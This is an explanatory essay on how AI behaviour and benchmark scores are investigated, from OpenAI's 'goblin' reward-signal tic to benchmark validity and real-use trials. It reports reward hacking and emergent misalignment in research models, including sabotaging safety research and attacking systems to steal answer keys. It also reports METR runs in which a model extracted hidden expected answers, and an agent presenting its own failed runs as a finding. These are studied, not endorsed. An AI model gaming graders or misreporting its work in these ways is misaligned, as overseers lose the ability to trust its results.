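After failing to test for sycophancy, a known risk, OpenAI next investigated a habit that nobody would have thought to test for. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. It found increases that did not seem alarming at the time. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors.

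The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it was most common. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

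This did not yet show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, and those instructions alone might have led it to mention goblins. But OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one model to the next.

To check, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how the reward signals had scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, it tended to give the responses with either word a higher score.

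Comparing responses to the same task controls for the possibility that some tasks both invite goblins and earn high scores. However, responses with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the word. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again. OpenAI does not report doing this, or how large the differences in score were. The signal would have made goblins more common in either case, but if it favoured playfulness, a repair that penalised only the word "goblin" would lead the model to use another playful word instead.

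The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a lower level without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so a habit that training reinforces after one prompt can easily appear after others.

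OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's responses for fine-tuning. If those responses mention goblins, the model learns to imitate them directly, whether or not any reward still favours them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

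In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

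*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write its own software tools. Early in training, code with several helper functions earned high rewards because it passed more tests. The model then added so many helpers that the name it declared for a tool no longer matched any function in the code. The total reward gave little sign of this failure, which the researchers could see only in a separate count of mismatched names.

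Outsiders could confirm the model's habit of mentioning goblins but not its source. Chatbot Arena's operators used their own traffic to plot a rise in creature words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Arena's statement and adds some small tests. In one, GPT-5.5 was asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it never mentioned a goblin. The post treats such results as evidence that training did not cause the habit, but ten responses can easily miss a habit that is rare outside certain settings.

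Only OpenAI could inspect the reward scores, so the explanations of both the flattery and the goblins come from the company alone. The newspaper's interviews add detail about the flattering update, but the people who described its cause were also insiders.

### Training on faulty rewards deliberately

In both of OpenAI's cases, the model did more of what the reward favoured. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated whether a faulty reward could also lead to misbehaviour that it had never rewarded. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, with automatic graders that a model could trick. They told models about the tricks in a prompt, or trained them on invented documents that described the tricks. They then trained the models on the tasks with reinforcement learning and tested them in unrelated situations.

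According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that had learned to exploit the graders also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the model already associates cheating with other misconduct, so reinforcing cheating also strengthens the other misconduct.

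The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was *inoculation prompting*, which means training the model with a system prompt that allows it to exploit the grader. The model still learns to do so, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour, presumably because exploiting the grader is no longer a sign of bad character when it is allowed.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 coding problems. Misalignment rose when the model began exploiting the grader, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculated models scored about as well as those that never learned to exploit the grader. Repairing the graders also kept misalignment low.

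The two researchers then tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting graders as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A developer who checked only the model's stated opinions would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

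Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a weaker effect when they trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In most runs the models learned to exploit the graders, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague for a violation in 65 per cent of trials of one test, yet its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8 per cent. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit, though the researchers tried each prompt in only one run of a small model.

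They also had to correct the measurements, because the original tests sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misalignment. One model became slightly more misaligned even when it trained on the same tasks with the exploits disabled, so not all of the increase in the other runs came from learning to exploit graders.

A larger Anthropic experiment shows why this kind of damage could escape notice. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the version they started from never did. Yet it appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, where misbehaving would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking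 in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real attacks by AI agents, though their experiment does not show that it caused any particular one.

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it expects a reward, a developer needs a test that changes what it expects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the copies' coding styles differ, each toward the style its graders supposedly reward, the more the model is seeking reward.

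This gap tended to grow between early and late versions of a model during an OpenAI training run without safety training. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit graders, the gap on one coding feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. The test assumes that the documents change what the model really expects. Jose and Stastny found that training on such documents works better for creating new associations than for overriding old ones, and preferences about coding style are probably closer to new associations.

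### Separating a faulty reward from other causes

The most informative evidence in these investigations came from comparisons that changed one thing at a time. The easiest is to run the same model with and without its system prompt, chosen personality or stored memories. If the odd behaviour disappears without them, the cause may be in the model's input rather than in a recent change to its rewards. If it persists, the cause is somewhere in training. The GPT-4o update changed both memory and rewards, and OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

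Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how large such an effect can be. They wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that a model might wrongly endorse, and counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. Across 14 models, without further training, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

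They also looked for sycophancy in human preference data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 28 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 20 per cent of the time. In another collection, Community Alignment, the figures were 16 and 14 per cent. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims, so a developer can't conclude from a model's sycophancy that its raters liked flattery. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

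If the cause is in training, the next step is to compare the tuned model with its base model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had both versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. This difference points to a cause after the initial training, but tuning includes more than learning from preferences. To test the role of preferences, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which contained more of the words that the tuned model overused. People preferred that one 52.4 per cent of the time. Such a slight preference would be hard to notice in any individual rater, but training on many thousands of comparisons could amplify it.

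A developer can then score matched outputs with each reward signal, as OpenAI did for the goblins. This identifies a signal that favours the behaviour, but does not measure how much of the behaviour it caused. To measure that, the developer has to retrain the model without the signal and keep everything else the same, preferably several times, since runs differ by chance. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs for each condition, which would be very expensive for a commercial model. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the training data at the same time, so if its later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone won't show which change was responsible.

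## Judging what a benchmark score measures

Before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the updated model did well on the company's offline tests, none of which measured flattery. A benchmark score shows how a model answered certain questions, but people usually want to draw a conclusion about an ability. To justify that conclusion, they have to define the ability, choose tasks that represent it, score the answers correctly, estimate the result's uncertainty and argue that the result carries over to the situations they care about.

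*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. The tasks should cover all the important aspects of the ability being tested, and the scores should predict later performance. Scores should also correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (*convergent validity*) but not with scores on tests of different ones (*discriminant validity*).

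### One benchmark, step by step

Bean and colleagues give the worked example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems published in 2021. It is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer, and a model gets credit if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

GSM8K's makers define the ability clearly, but they write that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure at either. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires. The problems also require arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, and if another developer doesn't, some of the difference between the two scores will come from arithmetic rather than reasoning. A better scoring rule would let the model answer with an expression, such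 as 12 × 7 − 5, and have the scoring program calculate the result.

GSM8K's makers had people write new problems from varied starting points, which is good sampling, and reported results over several runs with standard deviations. But the problems are public, so later models may have trained on them, which is probably why models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. The makers also didn't analyse the models' errors. Doing so might have shown whether the models failed at reasoning or at something else. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general requires a further argument.

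Some claims are too broad for any benchmark to support. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They accept that benchmarks are useful and object only to treating a finite set of tasks as a measure of general ability.

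### The review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how well researchers follow these steps, a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute (Bean and colleagues) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to screen these for relevance, which left 522, and 29 experts rejected 77 more by hand. The experts answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445 papers.

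| Step | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Chose tasks only because the data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Chose some tasks for that reason | a further 27.0% |
| Used exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |

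Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Easily available data can also mislead in ways that are hard to spot. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

Most papers in the review had only one main reviewer. When two experts independently coded a sample of 46, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the review's percentages therefore mean little, but even after correcting for a fairly large error, few papers would have used statistical tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the most influential.

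### Flawed tests and memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its influential benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Each task in the benchmark comes from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects. The model reads a description of the issue and changes the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the rest of the software still works. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept only 500.

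By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were at fault, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for something that the description left out. For example, one task's tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

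The 59.4 per cent is a share of the audited tasks, and equals about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best model was already close to that. But the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, based on the Django software, required a parameter called edit_only that wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1.

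OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and might have given hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks the models had memorised, so we can't tell how much memorisation raised their scores. Because flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, the scores could be too high or too low overall.

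OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks again came from real software projects, and many were too strict, vague or misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were flawed, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 per cent. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks, whether by guessing what the tests required or by knowing the answers.

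In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists. The second score would be especially useful because it would show whether a model's lead depends on flawed tasks.

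### How uncertain a score is

Even with perfect tests, a score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. If SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks were a random sample of similar programming tasks, a score of 80.9 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.4 points. The margin for the difference between two such scores would be about 5 points, so the 6-point gain that OpenAI described as slow progress was only just distinguishable from chance. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise, but that requires their results on each task.

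The uncertainty can be much larger when a model nears the top of a test. METR, a research group, estimates the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures for estimating an upper limit.

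A confidence interval also leaves out uncertainty about the scoring rule. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. As Notes from the Circus recounts, METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

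When an AI judge does the scoring, adding questions helps only up to a point, because the judge may favour a particular model's style on every question, and this bias doesn't average out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that, on three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions gave a more reliable comparison than one judge could with any number. On the fourth, a single judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30. The exact limits depend on which judges the researchers consider. "Reliable" here means only that a different set of judges would probably give similar results. All of them could still make the same mistake, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did when they checked summaries.

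### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

Many people read benchmark results as a sign of how much human work AI can do. In October 2026 Mercor, a company that makes its own benchmarks, published *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which compares existing benchmarks with a US Department of Labor list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that test models on realistic work and used a language model to match each question to the tasks on the list. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it.

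By this standard the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5 per cent of the total, in 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage is best for computer and mathematical jobs, with 29 of 36 occupations covered, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Benchmarks cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries do, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree. *AI Agents for Human Work*, an earlier project that matched tests to jobs in a similar way, also found that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, while 92.4 per cent of employment is in other fields.

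The 90 per cent is probably too high, because Mercor left out many benchmarks. It limited how many it included for each group of jobs and excluded those on which the best models already score close to the maximum. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, and that it can't say by how much. On the other hand, five questions are very few for judging how well a model does a task.

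Coverage also doesn't guarantee that a result carries over to real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work outside programming. They expect higher scores to go with more useful models. But the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while office workers often have to work out what needs doing and depend on other people's work. Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

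### A model's best and its reliable performance

A model may be able to do a task and still sometimes fail at it. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers measured how often each model answered correctly at least once in several tries, and how often it was right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

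The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100 per cent on the lenient measure for families but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time, and 16 in a row about 61 per cent of the time. The strict measure is the relevant one for someone who wants a model to process invoices unsupervised.

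These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The wrong answers were also concentrated in one area, with 73 per cent involving visual perception. Comparing best with consistent performance is still informative, since both measures use the same questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months and invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong.

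### Publishing only the best result

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by users' votes, had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time.

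Part of this gain is luck, the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a company submits 10 identical models and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 10 scores will be about 15 points above the models' true level. The researchers confirmed on the real Arena that submitting several versions helps even if they are identical or nearly so. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real because the company has found a better model. But a rival that could test only one version lacked that chance, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company tested.

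Developers who test repeatedly also learn what the site's voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there. A higher score would then mean that the model had improved, but only at pleasing those voters.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computation used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore raise them just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

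A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still reflect a real improvement in safety. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about blood-pressure tablets, which makes its users safer. But readers can't tell from the score whether the developer's safety work contributed anything. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in safety scores between models, leaving only 19 per cent for everything else, including chance. A fairer test of safety work is to compare a model with others of similar capability. The benchmark may also leave out dangers that grow with capability, such as help with cyberattacks.

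A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good either, as the same work points out, because random numbers would have no correlation with capability. Researchers need to show both that the benchmark measures something distinct from capability (discriminant validity) and that it agrees with other measures of the same property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both kinds of check to 56 benchmarks. Models that recognise when someone is testing them also pose a problem, since they may behave well only during the test.

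### Can rankings be right when scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are badly flawed but can be fixed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Its main example of their influence is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. In 2012 a neural network did far better on it than any other program, and that result started the current era of deep learning. Hardt says benchmarks like this succeed because they can rank models correctly even if the models' absolute scores don't carry over to other data.

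The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who collected new test pictures by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but those that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt later built a dataset deliberately very different from ImageNet and trained well-known image models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

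All the models in that second experiment learned from the same data, whereas today's language models learn from different data, and one may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt and colleagues have shown that this affects how models rank. Different benchmarks often ranked the same language models differently, but the rankings agreed much better once every model had received the same extra training for each benchmark before being tested on it. This supports Hardt's argument but also limits its use, because published leaderboards don't include this step and outsiders usually can't retrain a company's best model.

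Figures from Mercor show how much a ranking can change without such a correction. They compare scores on the public tasks of GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, with scores on an extended version whose tasks Mercor keeps private.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
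| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All the scores fall, and Claude Fable 5 moves from last place on the public tasks to first on the private ones. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2. This is weak evidence against Hardt's view because there are only five models. The other four models' public scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, so their order may be mostly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Claude Fable 5's rise, since its public score is about 6 points below the others. The other models may have benefited more from exposure to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may require somewhat different skills.

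## Comparing benchmark scores with results in real use

To find out whether a benchmark predicts how useful a model will be, researchers have to measure usefulness separately. Comparing public tasks with private ones doesn't do this, because it only compares one test with another. Researchers instead choose an outcome users care about, such as whether someone with chest pain decides to call an ambulance, measure it without using the benchmark's questions or scoring, and compare the results with the benchmark scores. The second measurement has to be independent because two measures with the same fault will agree, as the A/B test and the thumbs reward did for the flattering GPT-4o update.

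A benchmark score may predict how often a model will succeed in real use, or only which of two models will do better. Researchers can check a predicted success rate with a single model, but they need several models to check a predicted ranking, and most studies of real use include only a few.

The simplest design is to give models real work and have experts grade the output. This shows whether the output is good enough to use, but not whether people do better with the model than without it. Testing that requires a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use the model, so that other differences between the groups tend to average out. Records of deployed use cover far more tasks, including work that researchers might not think to test. However, users decide when to use the model, and there is usually no comparison group. The records show how often a model succeeds at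 the tasks people give it, which may differ from how much it helps them.

### Grading a model's work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of models' capabilities and also tests models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues for choosing tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. When the researcher Anson Ho tried this in February 2026, AI failed all of his tasks.

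In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It attempted each task once, without human help.

The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why this doesn't put AI two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important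 finding about the models it was studying.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of its benchmark index, but when people graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

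The 17-point gap depends on few tasks. In a set of 11, as in October, moving one task from no marks to full marks changes the average by 9 points, so two tasks could account for the whole gap. The criteria also come from a single employer. Still, many users had a similar impression of Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi reports mostly negative feedback and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, its scores on AI-graded benchmarks would be too high, and grading by hand would be one of the few ways to detect this.

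### Medical advice in the hands of the public

Expert grading assesses a model working alone, but most people use a chat model by talking to it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant.

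Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind that choice. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

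| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants in each of the three groups with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group was just as good at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants with a model named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47 per cent of the control group did.

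In the transcripts, participants often left out details that the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants supplied more symptoms later in 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, so participants had to choose among them. They did only slightly better than that, with 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their final answers correct.

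The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

To test whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, the model scored above 80 per cent on MedQA but the participants' success rate was below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that acted as patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and the two groups' results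 correlated only weakly.

The participants were acting out written scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the advice. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions, but MedQA would not measure that improvement because it does not test conversation. A developer who raised a model's MedQA score from 90 to 95 per cent would have no reason to expect the increase to fix these failures.

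### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, whose summary Language Log reproduces in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

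The trial's 16 participants already knew their code very well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. With so few people and essentially one set of tools, the trial could not show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would have helped more. It did show that AI good enough to attract many professional users could still slow some of them down.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach reports the results in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's time.

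By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated its benefit. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 40 per cent of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 20 per cent. If programmers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the average saving on the remaining tasks falls to about 13 per cent.

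METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates an overall time saving of 6 per cent and finds that it varied by task and programmer. The programmers reported much larger gains, so a survey of users would have been a poor substitute for the trial.

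The group also asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review fixes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these fixes. The agents could not revise their work after comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the result is better evidence of how much the tests overlook than of the best an agent could do with feedback.

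### Records of deployed use

A company that uses its own models every day can count how often they succeed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's published figures about its research staff. In March 2026 the company's coding agents completed 23 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by the autumn they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

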